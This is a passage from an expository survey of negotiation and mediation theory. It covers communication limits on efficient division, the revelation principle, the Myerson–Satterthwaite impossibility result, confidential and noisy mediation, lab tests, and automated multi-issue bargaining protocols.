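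If the first party valued A at 4 instead of 3, the only efficient division would give it A alone, and if it instead valued B at 5 rather than 4, the only efficient division would give it B alone. A small rise in the value of any bundle changes which division is best, so a protocol that always finds the best division needs information about every bundle. Two items form three non-empty bundles, and *L* items form 2^*L* − 1.

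Nisan and Segal prove that in the worst case the parties must communicate at least that many numbers, which is more than a billion for 30 items. The proof assumes that everyone tells the truth, so honesty does not remove the limit. A brilliant mediator does not remove it either, because even someone who already knew the best division would have to communicate as many numbers to prove to an outsider that it was the best.

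Settling for a good deal rather than the best one helps only to a limited extent. Two parties can always secure at least half of the best total by giving everything to whichever of them values the whole set more. To guarantee any larger share, they may still need to exchange information that grows exponentially with the number of items. For 40 items, Nisan and Segal put this amount at about 16 gigabytes, which an average typist would need 164 years to type without stopping.

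The limit concerns worst-case guarantees, so it does not contradict the good results in simulations. Nisan and Segal show that for some probability distributions of preferences, even the average negotiation requires exponential communication, but they do not claim that those distributions are realistic.

#### Preferences that avoid the limit

Parties can avoid the limit if everyone knows beforehand that their preferences have a suitable structure. For example, the items may be *substitutes*, meaning that a rise in the price of one never makes a party want less of another. A matching couch and chair are not substitutes, because a buyer who can no longer afford the couch has less use for the chair. When the items are substitutes, a single price for each is enough to support an efficient division, and the parties can get as close to an efficient division as they like with a manageable number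 of messages.

A weaker condition is that each extra item is worth less to a party the more it already has. The parties can then secure half of the best total value by taking the items one at a time and giving each to whoever would gain more from it, but full efficiency is not guaranteed.

Utility graphs rely on a different structure, in which links join only small sets of issues. If the links join only pairs, a party can describe its preferences over many issues in a fairly short list of numbers. Finding the best contract from those lists may still be hard. Each party in the 100-clause simulation could have sent its 5,050 numbers to a computer instantly, but the computer would have had no quick method that was certain to find the best contract. Splitting the issues into groups makes the calculation manageable if the links are sparse enough for a few connecting issues to separate the groups.

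Such a structure helps the parties whether or not they have a mediator. The seller in the 2005 experiment could handle 50 linked items because it knew which links were possible and could split the items into groups. Without any known structure, a mediator faces the same worst-case limit as two parties bargaining directly. The size of a deal is therefore a weaker reason to use a mediator than the risk that the two sides might not be willing to give each other the information that makes the search easy.

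## The economists' case: a mediator controls what each side learns

Economists usually study mediation in deals simple enough that anyone could search the possible terms, often with only a price to settle. The parties in these models fail to agree because each knows something the other does not, such as the least it would accept. *Settlement* (Daughety, 1997), a survey of models of bargaining before trial, describes how economists moved from blaming failed settlements on intransigence to explaining them by what each side knows. A mediator who is no better at searching than the parties might still help by hearing each side in confidence and choosing what to pass on.

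### What a mediator can always match

Suppose a buyer and a seller haggle over a house, each using the strategy that is best for them given the other's. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an *equilibrium*. A mediator could replace the haggling. Each party tells the mediator in confidence what the house is worth to them. The mediator works out how the haggling would have gone under those two strategies and proposes the resulting deal, if any.

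Neither party can gain by lying to this mediator. A buyer that understates how much it values the house gets the deal it would have got by haggling as if the house were worth that lower amount. It could have haggled that way without a mediator, but it chose a different strategy because that served it better.

This argument is called the *revelation principle*. A mediator who takes confidential reports can achieve whatever any bargaining procedure achieves in equilibrium, with both parties telling the truth. Roger Myerson extended the principle to mediators who can only recommend a deal, in which case each party must also find it best to accept the recommendation. Economists can therefore find the limits of what any procedure can achieve by studying only mediators to whom the parties have reason to be honest.

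The principle guarantees that the right mediator does at least as well as direct bargaining, but not that a mediator can do better. It also rests on strong assumptions, namely that the mediator knows how likely each party's possible values are, announces a rule in advance, and keeps to it.

### Profitable sales that no mediator can rescue

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, used the principle to find such a limit. A seller owns an object that a buyer wants, and each knows only its own value for it. They prove that no procedure can complete every profitable sale if honesty must be in each party's interest, neither party may expect to lose by taking part, and no outsider contributes money. The theorem assumes that the two ranges of possible values overlap and that every value within each range is possible. It also applies to arbitrators if the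 parties can decline to take part.

Getting both sides to report their values honestly and completing every profitable sale can require an outside subsidy. Suppose both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A mediator could charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither party's report would affect its own price, so neither would have a reason to lie. But if the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.5, the buyer pays 0.5 and the seller receives 0.8, and someone else has to provide the missing 0.3. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that any procedure that completes every profitable sale needs an average subsidy of at least 1/6, which is as large as the average gain from the sales themselves.

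Without a subsidy, the best procedure completes a sale only when the buyer values the object at least 1/4 more than the seller does. If *d* is the gap between the two values, gaps of size *d* have a probability density of 1 − *d*, and the expected gain is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from *d* = 1/4 to *d* = 1, which equals 9/64.

That is about 84% of the possible 1/6. The procedure loses 7 of every 16 profitable sales, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

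Two sealed envelopes do equally well. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a double auction like the one Raiffa proposed, in which the parties trade at the average of their two prices if the buyer's is higher. If *v* is the buyer's value and *c* the seller's, the rule has an equilibrium in which

buyer's price = ⅔*v* + 1/12

seller's price = ⅔*c* + 1/4.

If the buyer values the item at 0.8 and the seller values it at 0.5, the buyer bids about 0.62, the seller bids about 0.58, and they trade at 0.60. If the buyer's value is only 0.7, it bids 0.55 and the sale fails, although both would have gained at a price of 0.60. The buyer's bid exceeds the seller's exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by more than 1/4. In this problem, then, a mediator who questions both sides in confidence adds nothing to a simple exchange of bids.

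| Procedure | When a sale happens | Share of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider pays a subsidy | whenever the buyer's value is higher | 100% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy, or sealed bids | when the gap is at least 1/4 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | when both accept the price | 75% |
| Broker who maximises its own profit | when the gap is at least 1/2 | 50% |

A fixed price gives the parties no reason to lie about their values, and it works fairly well. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proves that the loss is at most half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's. A broker can do more harm than a fixed price. Myerson and Satterthwaite find that when the parties can trade only through a broker who wants to make money, the broker allows only the most profitable sales and, in this example, keeps half of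 the gains from them.

The theorem has exceptions. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. The only profitable sale is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 always secures it. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that each party values every extra dollar equally, and find cases in which all profitable sales can go through.

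### Noise that makes honesty safe

To improve on direct bargaining, a mediator must do something with the parties' information that they could not do themselves. In a 1994 law review article, Jennifer Gerarda Brown and Ian Ayres argued that mediators create value by controlling the flow of information between the parties. In Raiffa's halfway-house sale, for example, a mediator who hears both parties' limits in confidence could announce only that a deal is possible. This would give both parties a reason to keep talking without revealing either's limit to the other.

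*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) examines a case in which the mediator should go further and sometimes garble the message. One party knows a fact that the other has to act on. Suppose a manufacturer knows how many spare parts a customer will need next year, while the customer knows only that any number from 0 to 1,200 is equally likely. The customer wants to order the number it will need, but the manufacturer wants it to order 300 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and the order it wants.

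If the customer believed whatever figure the manufacturer gave, the manufacturer would overstate the need by 300. A vaguer statement would also be unreliable. Suppose the manufacturer says only whether the need is below or above 200, and the customer orders the middle of that range, either 100 or 700. A manufacturer that knows the need is 150 would like an order of 450. Since 700 is closer to 450 than 100 is, it would falsely say "above". With a bias this large, the customer can learn nothing reliable from a single message, so it orders 600 regardless.

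Now a mediator asks the manufacturer the same question privately. If the answer is "below", the mediator recommends an order of 300. If the answer is "above", it recommends 700 with a probability of 90% and 300 with a probability of 10%. The manufacturer that wants an order of 450 now prefers to tell the truth, because 300 is closer than 700. The customer is willing to follow a recommendation of 300 because it cannot tell which answer led to it, and the average need across all cases with that recommendation is exactly 300. The customer's typical error (the root mean square) falls from about 346 parts to 300, and the manufacturer gains equally.

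Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can do better than this rule. If the manufacturer wants no more than 150 extra parts, an eighth of the range, two rounds of talk do as well as the best mediator. If it wants between 150 and 600 extra, the best mediator does strictly better than any conversation of finite length. If it wants more than 600 extra, half the range, neither talk nor mediation helps.

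A mediator who only relayed or withheld the manufacturer's answer would be useless here, because the manufacturer could do that itself. But an unreliable channel could add the noise instead of a person. Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura, who first proposed the scheme, described a channel that sometimes replaces the message with a random one.

### Hiding weakness from a strong opponent

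*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two sides that dispute a resource. Each side is either strong or weak, and only that side knows which. They can agree on a division or fight, and fighting destroys part of the resource. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) uses a version of this model in an experiment, where the resource is worth 100 points and 70 survive a fight. If the sides fight, two equally matched sides get 35 each, and a strong side gets all 70 against a weak one.

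If each side is strong with probability one half, a strong side expects 52.5 points from fighting an unknown opponent, so it refuses an even split. The best mediator asks both sides in confidence how strong they are, and responds as follows:

| Reports | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| both weak | proposes 50–50 |
| one strong, one weak | proposes 70–30 for the strong side with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
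| both strong | proposes 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise quits, and they fight |

A strong side that receives a 50–50 proposal cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The opponent is strong with probability 4/7, so fighting would bring 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 points on average, the same as the proposal. If the strong side knew its opponent was weak, it would fight for 70 points.

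A weak side gains nothing by pretending to be strong. If it is honest, it gets 50 points against a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 against a strong one, or 43.75 overall. If it claims to be strong, it averages 62.5 against a weak opponent but only 25 against a strong one, because the mediator might quit. Its overall average is still 43.75.

The two sides fight only when both are strong and the mediator quits. This happens one time in eight, so peace prevails 87.5% of the time. If each side always learned the other's strength, as it would from truthful direct talk, the best rule could secure peace only 80% of the time. A strong side would then insist on 70 against every weak opponent, which would give weak sides more to gain by lying. Deterring them would require more fights between sides that both claim to be strong.

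Hörner and colleagues also state when the mediator has this advantage. Let *γ* be a strong side's gain from fighting a weak opponent instead of splitting evenly, divided by its loss from fighting a strong one. Let *λ* be the odds that a side is strong. If *λ* is at least *γ*, strong sides accept an even split without help. Otherwise, the mediator does strictly better than the simple forms of talk in the model if *γ* is below 1, meaning that fights are very damaging, or if *λ* is more than half of *γ*. Here *γ* is 20/15, so the mediator helps when the probability of being strong is between 40% and 57%.

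They also prove that a mediator, who cannot enforce a settlement, secures peace as often as an arbitrator who can. An arbitrator would give a strong side 62.5 points against a weak one. A strong side would reject 62.5 if it knew its opponent was weak, so the mediator sometimes proposes 70 and sometimes 50, which gives the strong side the same average.

The scheme depends on the mediator being willing to quit when two strong sides would both accept an even split. If weak sides expected the mediator to always keep trying for peace, they would all claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may achieve no more than direct talks would. Professional mediators have reputations to protect, and Brown and Ayres, cited by Casella and colleagues, describe practical ways for them to commit to quitting.

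Whether a mediator helps also depends on what kind of secret each side holds. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*, found that direct communication could achieve anything a go-between could in a model where each side's secret is its own cost of fighting. In Hörner and colleagues' model, the secret is strength, which also changes what the opponent would get from a fight. A buyer's standing offer from another firm is closer to a private cost, while a firm's knowledge of how a lawsuit between the parties would end is closer to strength.

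### Bargainers who might never give in

John Dunlop, a veteran mediator and former US labor secretary, described another way to hide information. In a deadlock, each side fears that proposing a compromise will make the other think it is ready to give in completely. The mediator therefore asks each side privately whether it would accept a package, and announces it only if both say yes.

*Mediation in Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning, 2021) shows that this technique can work, but only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even though both sides have said yes. Two bargainers divide a dollar. Each may be stubborn, meaning it demands a fixed share, such as 75 cents, and never accepts less. Flexible bargainers imitate stubborn ones, because one that reveals its flexibility has to concede immediately. They hold out against each other, and the delay makes a deal worth less to both. If both sides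 are equally likely to be stubborn, a flexible bargainer gets an average of 25 cents, the same as if it had conceded at the start.

Suppose Dunlop's mediator privately proposes an even split and every flexible bargainer says yes. A bargainer that says yes and then hears nothing knows that its opponent is stubborn, and gives in. A flexible opponent would therefore do better to say no and collect 75 cents. Fanning proves that this problem remains even if the parties say yes only some of the time.

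If the mediator sometimes fails to announce a deal that both sides accepted, a bargainer who hears nothing can no longer be sure that its opponent is stubborn. In a 2019 draft of the article, Fanning works through a case in which each side is stubborn with probability one half and the mediator announces only 38% of the deals that both accept. After a silence, a flexible bargainer puts the probability that its opponent is stubborn at 62% instead of 100%. It therefore holds out for a while, which makes saying no less attractive. Flexible bargainers average 30 cents. If only a quarter of bargainers are stubborn, the mediator can announce 79% of the deals, and the average rises to 40 cents.

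The draft also describes the best mediator when both sides are in the same position and do not withdraw earlier offers. This mediator improves on direct bargaining if the parties dislike risk, or if the share that stubborn bargainers demand is larger than the probability that a bargainer is stubborn. Fanning (2023), in *Optimal Dynamic Mediation*, adds that the mediator should question the parties immediately but wait before suggesting agreements, and should bring flexible pairs to agreement first.

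Fanning's model has only one equilibrium without a mediator, so it gives a clear baseline. Many other models of repeated offers have a large number of equilibria. In some of these equilibria, the parties come close to Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit without a mediator, though by strategies that Fanning finds unintuitive, and in others they do very badly. How much a mediator adds in these models depends on which equilibrium the parties would otherwise have played.

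Fanning concludes that mediators should not have incentives to reach early agreements and suggests that this may be why they usually charge by the hour. A mediator whose fee depended on a settlement would find it hard to keep quiet about a deal that both sides had just accepted.

### A test with students

Casella and colleagues tested Hörner and colleagues' mediator in 12 sessions, each with 12 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In half of the sessions, each participant was strong with probability one half, and in the others with probability one third. Participants were paired at random for every round. In 20 rounds, they sent each other a message about their strength, or stayed silent, and then made demands. In another 20, they sent the message to a computer that followed the best mediator's rule, which they could see throughout.

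| | Direct talk | Computer mediator | Theory's best case with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half strong: weak players who admit it | 31% | 57% | 100% |
| Half strong: peace | 57% | 55% | 87.5% |
| One third strong: weak players who admit it | 30% | 64% | 100% |
| One third strong: peace | 49% | 46% | 78% |

Confidentiality made weak players far more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not produce more peace. The results for direct talk are close to those expected in some of its equilibria, so the lack of improvement seems to be because the mediator did worse than predicted.

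Part of the reason is that many weak players still claimed to be strong, so the computer quit more often than it would have with honest players. When half of the players were strong, strong players who had reported honestly also rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals. They had some reason to, because a strong player is indifferent between fighting and accepting 50 only if everyone tells the truth. If 38% of weak players claim to be strong, roughly the rate in the experiment, a strong player who receives a 50–50 proposal is more likely to face a weak opponent, and fighting is worth about 51 points.

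One point is a small difference, and most players lost little through their mistakes. In the same sessions, 93% of participants lost less than 5% of their best possible earnings through their choices when they were strong, and 64% did when they were weak. But the mediator's rule leaves no margin for error, so small mistakes led to many more fights. When a third of the players were strong, the rule did not require the mediator to hide anything, yet peace was still much less common than predicted.

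Participants who took the mediator's role did worse than the computer, with peace in 50% and 40% of rounds. They had no training and no reputation to protect, so their results are weak evidence about professionals. Casella and colleagues suggest changing the computer's rule so that honesty and acceptance are clearly better than the alternatives, even if this slightly lowers the theoretical rate of peace. Real mediators may also help in ways the experiment excluded. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2021) studied telephone negotiations between businesses over used cars. It found that high-performing mediators were 22% more likely than low performers to close a deal, largely because they brought the parties to agreement faster.

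### Doing without the mediator

Even where filtering information helps, the parties may be able to do it themselves. Françoise Forges, in *Universal Mechanisms* (1990), and Imre Bárány, in *Fair Distribution Protocols* (1992), showed that four or more parties can reproduce a mediator's work by exchanging messages. For example, one party can relabel the list of possible recommendations and another can pick from the relabelled list, so neither knows which recommendation a third will receive. If there are enough parties, they can also detect cheating by checking one another's messages.

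With only two parties, nobody else can do the relabelling, but they can use encryption. Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin describe a method in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000). Suppose a buyer and a supplier have a list of paired recommendations, one for each of them, and want to draw a pair at random so that each sees only its own half. The buyer encrypts the pairs, shuffles them and sends them to the supplier. The supplier picks one pair and disguises the buyer's half so that the buyer cannot recognise where it was in the list. The supplier also adds a secret number to its own half, which this type of encryption allows without decoding, and sends both halves back. The buyer decodes both, which gives it its own recommendation and a number it cannot interpret, and returns the number. The supplier subtracts its secret number and reads its recommendation.

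Their method covers recommendations that do not depend on what the parties report. A more general technique, secure computation, lets two parties apply any agreed rule to secret inputs and learn only the result. The technique is compatible with the finding by Goltsman and colleagues that talk sometimes achieves less than mediation, because their model assumes that each party understands every message as soon as it arrives, whereas encryption relies on messages that would take an impractical amount of computing to decode.

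Such a protocol also removes the risk of a biased mediator. In a working paper, Yamaguchi notes that many real intermediaries share the interests of one of the parties they serve. But a professional mediator who has quit may be harder to bring back than a protocol is to rerun. If the protocol tells two strong sides to fight, they can run it again until it proposes an even split, and weak sides that foresee this will claim to be strong.

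### From one issue to packages

Most of these models have one issue, whether a price, a share or a quantity. The revelation principle holds for any number of issues, but it doesn't account for the time and effort of reporting. With several issues, a confidential report has to cover every possible package, and in the worst cases that Nisan and Segal studied, it would be impossibly long.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem also remains. A buyer and a supplier that both know the best package can still fail to sign it, because each may hide its reservation value in the hope of a larger payment. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties who negotiate over two assets, with three private numbers each, which is a small step towards packages. However, having many issues can make the parties more honest and make direct bargaining more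 efficient.

Parties to a complex deal may not know their own scores, so a mediator can also control how much they learn about them. In *Mediation Design*, Gottardi and Mezzetti study a mediator who uses "reality checks" to decide how much a buyer and a seller learn about their own values, and then proposes a price.

Fanning argues that mediators can help more when there are several issues. Suppose the buyer in the three-issue order stubbornly demands a package worth 87 points to itself and 40 to the supplier, while the supplier demands one worth 88 to itself and 40 to the buyer. If each is equally likely to give in first, the buyer averages 63.5 points and the supplier 64, before subtracting any loss from delay. The deal with a high price, fast delivery and half of the warranty gives the buyer 65 and the supplier 72.5 for certain. If they were negotiating only over price, a compromise halfway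 between the two demands would be worth no more to either party than an even chance of getting its own demand or the other's, unless the parties disliked risk.

Packages are also harder to propose without giving secrets away. A proposed price for the halfway house reveals little about either side's limit, but an efficient package reveals the sides' priorities, as the proposals in Raiffa's post-settlement procedure do. To conceal those priorities, the mediator would sometimes have to propose a package it knew was inefficient, much as Fanning's mediator sometimes stays silent about a deal both sides would accept.

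## The case for bargaining without a mediator

Parties that bargain directly have much better options than haggling over one issue at a time. They can offer whole packages, tailor each offer to the other side's last demand, make several offers at once, and agree beforehand on rules for overriding a refusal. Researchers have worked out the limits of each method, and in one simulation the parties did as well without a mediator as with one.

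### Who gains from a package offer

Fatima and colleagues found that only bargaining over whole packages leads to efficient deals. In their model, each issue is a pie for the parties to divide. The parties take turns making offers until a deadline, and all the pies shrink with each turn to represent the loss from delay. The proposer calculates what the other side could get by refusing and making the next offer, and gives it exactly that much. Many packages would do this, so the proposer picks the one that is best for itself. It gives way first on the issue where it loses the least for each point the other side gains.

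Suppose the buyer and supplier can settle each issue in the three-issue order partway, and neither has a deal with anyone else to fall back on. There is time for only two offers, and waiting for the second halves every score. If the supplier refuses the buyer's opening offer, it can demand everything in the second round, and the buyer has to accept or get nothing. The supplier would then get half of 100 points, so the buyer must offer it 50 now. The buyer gives up the fewest points by going five-sixths of the way to the high price and keeping fast delivery and a long warranty, which leaves it with about 83 points.

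If the buyer and supplier bargain over the issues separately but at the same time, the supplier can threaten to delay agreement on each one, so the buyer has to give it half of each.

| Scores (buyer, supplier) | Buyer makes the first offer | Supplier makes the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole packages | 83, 50 | 50, 85 |
| Separate issues | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

The package deals are efficient whoever opens. But in talks this short, the opener keeps the whole joint gain, and the other side gets the same 50 points as before. Likewise, in an example from Fatima and colleagues, putting all three issues into one package raises the opener's score from 3.75 to 5.125 and leaves the other side's at 0.875. With time for three offers, both the buyer and the supplier would gain from packages. If the buyer opened, their scores would rise from 75 and 25 points with separate issues to about 86 and 42.5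 with packages.

Settling the issues one after another is worse than settling them separately at the same time, because the later issues lose value while the parties deal with the earlier ones. However, Fatima and colleagues cite a different model, by Bac and Raff, in which settling issues in sequence can be better when one party does not know how patient the other is.

In the fuller version of the model, neither side knows the other's priorities, only which sets of priorities are possible and how likely each is. The party making an offer designs it for an opponent with one of these sets, and a refusal rules that set out. If each side has *r* possible sets, the parties agree by round 2*r* − 1 or the deadline, whichever comes first. With five possible sets each, they might not agree until round nine. If every round halves the pies, only 1/256 of their value is left by then. The deal is still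 efficient in the sense that no other division of the remaining value would be better for both parties, but both would have preferred the same deal eight rounds earlier.

Two features of the model make efficiency easier to reach. First, any deal is better for both parties than no deal, so neither can bluff about a reservation value. Such bluffing causes profitable sales to fail in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Second, each party's scores add up issue by issue. Fatima and colleagues allow one kind of link, in which a party cares how its share of one issue compares with its share of another, but the total is still a weighted sum, so it cannot describe a couch and a chair that are worth more as a pair. They acknowledge that with preferences like that, package offers may no longer be efficient, because the parties can only approximate the best trade.

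### Staying close to the other side's last demand

A party may know nothing about the other side's priorities. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, designed a strategy for this situation. Before conceding anything, a party looks at all the packages that are worth as much to it as its own last offer and proposes the one most similar to the other side's last demand. The party is no worse off, and the other side may like the new package much better than the old one.

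In the order example, the buyer might open by demanding a low price, fast delivery and a long warranty. Suppose the supplier has lowered its target to 60 points. Four packages meet that target. The one with a high price, fast delivery and a long warranty differs from the buyer's demand only on price, while the others differ on two or three issues. The supplier therefore proposes that package, (80, 60). This deal is efficient, and the supplier found it without a third party and without knowing any of the buyer's scores.

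The strategy works because a demand reveals something about the preferences of the side making it. Faratin and colleagues point out that if a seller has asked £20 for a service, a client can guess that the seller would rather have £18 than £10. The client needs no history of earlier deals and no detailed model of the seller, which would take many encounters to build. The program's running time grows only in proportion to the number of issues.

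Choosing packages by similarity can, however, miss a deal that is better for both sides. Suppose the supplier still insists on 75 points. The only package worth exactly 75 to the supplier has a high price, slow delivery and a long warranty, and gives the buyer 30. Both sides would prefer the package with fast delivery and a short warranty, which gives the buyer 50 and the supplier 85. But both packages differ from the buyer's demand on two issues, and the supplier can't tell from the demand that the buyer cares more about delivery than about the warranty. A supplier that knew this could give delivery more weight when measuring similarity.

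The strategy also rewards an extreme opening demand. Faratin and colleagues note that a seller who starts at £40 should do better than one who starts at £20, because the client's offers follow the seller upwards. They acknowledge that parties may misrepresent their preferences, but focus on how hard the calculation is. The idea of similarity would work with any preferences, but their search program assumes that the issues are independent.

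### Several offers at a time

When issues are linked, a party may have trouble finding all the packages that meet its target, and the other side learns little from one offer about where to look. The direct method in *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* lets each party send several packages per turn, a rule from earlier work by Lai and colleagues. The other side can accept one, send several of its own or quit.

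Before the talks, each party's program uses that party's preferences to search for good packages that differ widely from one another. During the talks, it combines these with the packages it receives, taking the settlements on some issues from one package and the rest from the other. It then offers those that meet its current target and are closest to the other side's latest offers.

The study illustrates this with a buyer and a seller at a furniture fair, who must agree on a price level, a chair and a table, with ten options for each. The buyer wants a low price and a table that suits the chair. The seller wants a high price but also has strong preferences about which table to sell. Scores run from 0 to 1.

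| Package | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's opening offer: price level 1, chair 1, table 6 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Seller's opening offer: price level 8, chair 1, table 1 | 0.18 | not given |
| Buyer's combination: price level 1, chair 1, table 1 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The buyer's program found the last package by combining its own low price with the seller's table. The seller rejected it at first because the seller was still demanding more. One round later, the seller offered two packages with that price and table, and the buyer accepted the one with chair 2, which was also worth 0.81 and 0.69. No package has a higher product of the two scores.

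Larger tests had six issues with ten possible settlements each, which made a million possible packages. Each program considered about 1,510 packages on average, and the deals were as good as those between programs that could look up all million. A program that did all its searching before the talks had to consider 5,506 packages to do equally well, because it spent much of its effort on packages the other side would never want. Allowing more offers per turn also improved the deals.

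These results show that two programs can handle linked issues without a mediator, at least on a small scale. The tests had four to seven issues, compared with the 100 clauses in Klein and colleagues' simulation. Both programs lowered their targets at the same steady rate and had the same deadline, and neither tried to mislead the other. A party that expected its opponent to learn from its offers might make some offers to mislead it.

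### Secret marks on partial packages

*An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2012) goes further and proves that its method ends in an efficient package even when issues are linked. The parties build packages one issue at a time, in a randomly drawn order. In each round, each party secretly marks the partial package that could still lead to its best result. Once both have marked the same partial package, even in different rounds, they can extend it with any settlement of the next issue. A complete package that both have marked becomes a deal.

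Suppose the draw puts delivery first, then price, then the warranty. The buyer first marks fast delivery, and the supplier marks slow delivery. In the second round each marks the other option, so both options stay open. In the fourth, both mark fast delivery with a high price, which could still bring the buyer 80 points or the supplier 85, depending on the warranty. The buyer then marks the long warranty, and the supplier marks the short one. In the sixth round the supplier also marks the long warranty, which makes (80, 60) a deal. If the buyer marks the short warranty in the same round, (50, 85) also becomes a deal, and a random draw decides between them.

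When Li and colleagues simulated negotiations over 100 yes-or-no issues, each program had to consider only about 155 packages on average, over about 168 rounds. But the issues were linked more simply than in Klein and colleagues' contract, because preferences on one issue could depend on at most five others, and these dependencies could not form a loop.

The proof assumes that each party always marks its best remaining option. In the sixth round, the supplier could instead mark a low price with slow delivery and wait for the buyer to accept the short warranty. If the buyer did, the only deal would be (50, 85). Each party must also cooperate at the end by disclosing any other packages it likes just as much as the deal, in case the other side prefers one.

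The method still needs a third party to store each side's marks and report when they match, because neither side may see the other's. A sealed program could do this without proposing anything or exercising judgement.

### When the total is easier to guess than the parts

So far the parties have followed a prescribed strategy. Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, instead let each party do whatever serves it best. They argue that a deal covering many issues can make the parties more honest, provided both have a good idea of the total gain available.

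Their example is a seller, Alice, with four rugs that a buyer, Bob, might want. Alice values each rug at either $0 or $8, and Bob values each at either $2 or $10. Both know that each of the four possible combinations occurs exactly once, but neither knows which rug has which combination. The values might be as follows:

| Rug | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Gain from a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
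| 2 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| 3 | $8 | $10 | $2 |
| 4 | $8 | $2 | none |

Alice sees only her own column. She knows that three rugs should change hands for a total gain of $14, and that two of them should be rugs 1 and 2, but she cannot tell whether the third should be rug 3 or rug 4. She can offer Bob either set of three for $15 and let him choose. Bob takes rugs 1, 2 and 3, which are worth $22 to him, and he and Alice each gain $7.

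Now suppose Alice pretends that rugs 3 and 4 are the ones she does not value. To keep up the pretence, she has to offer those two and either of the others for $15. Bob takes rugs 1, 3 and 4, which are also worth $22 to him, so he still gains $7. Alice receives $15 for rugs worth $16 to her, so she loses $1. Because both sides know the total, Bob can insist on his share of it, and any loss Alice causes by lying comes out of her share.

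If Alice and Bob bargain over each rug separately, this protection disappears. Alice does not know which of rugs 1 and 2 Bob values at only $2, so to sell both immediately she would have to ask no more than $2 for each. She would rather ask for more, sell the one he values highly and come back to the other later. Jackson and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this example is inefficient under rug-by-rug bargaining but efficient when the two can bargain over sets of rugs. Alice and Bob then need no mediator who knows the odds, and no special rules beyond the freedom to make offers on any set.

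With a single rug, the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified returns in a mild form. *Negotiation as the Art of the Deal* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2018) calculates that, in a scaled-up version of the example, the best possible procedure would lose 10/3 from an average gain of 70, or about 5%. But someone who knew the odds would have to design that procedure and enforce its rules, and ordinary haggling could lose more.

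#### How well the parties must know the total

Real parties seldom know the total exactly. But if a deal has many parts whose values are unrelated, high and low values tend to cancel out. With independent rugs like Alice's, the average gain is $3.50 per rug, and the total typically differs from its expected value by about 110% divided by the square root of the number of rugs. That is 55% for four rugs, 11% for a hundred and 3.5% for a thousand.

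Jackson and colleagues found that even slight uncertainty creates many additional equilibria, in which one side draws extreme conclusions from an unexpected offer. To rule these out, they assume that both parties occasionally make small mistakes, so an unexpected offer need not mean much.

Values that move together do not cancel out. If Alice needs cash, all her rugs may be worth less to her, and Bob will not learn how badly she needs it by adding more rugs to the deal. A rival offer for the whole order creates the same difficulty, because it is a single number that the other side cannot see and it affects the total however many issues the order contains. Figueroa and Skreta also find that with two assets, whether efficient trade is possible depends on who owns them and whether they are worth more together or apart, so adding issues does not automatically help.

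Large deals also need a shorter way to make offers, because pricing every possible set of 100 rugs would take about 10^30 prices. In the 2018 lecture, the seller can instead state what each item is worth to it and promise to accept any deal that gives it a certain gain. The buyer then works out the best deal. This is a one-way version of Raiffa's full exchange of information, and it is safe only because the buyer already knows roughly how much gain there is to share. If the issues are linked, the buyer also has to do the whole search for the best deal.

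Some evidence from human negotiators supports the theory. Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, report laboratory experiments in which efficient trade was possible even though neither side knew which bundle was best. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, found that people often traded the efficient set of issues without full information, but this depended on their being free to negotiate over bundles. More information increased agreement when there was little to gain, but it could backfire by encouraging people to take risks.

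The 2016 paper also points to the rarity of strikes. It cites figures from the economist John Kennan showing that American workers have lost an average of about 20 minutes a year to strikes since 1990, although wage contracts cover many issues on which unions and employers hide their preferences. This shows that the two sides usually reach an agreement, but their agreements may still miss joint gains, as the contracts signed by Raiffa's students did.

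### Dice and tokens instead of a mediator

Klein and colleagues, who made the search case for a mediator, also listed two drawbacks of their annealing mediator. It sometimes continued from drafts that the parties had rejected, and a mediator with the power to ignore votes might use it to favour one side. It was also slow, and the parties might not trust it with the information it would need to choose better proposals. The researchers therefore designed a version in which the parties run the search themselves.

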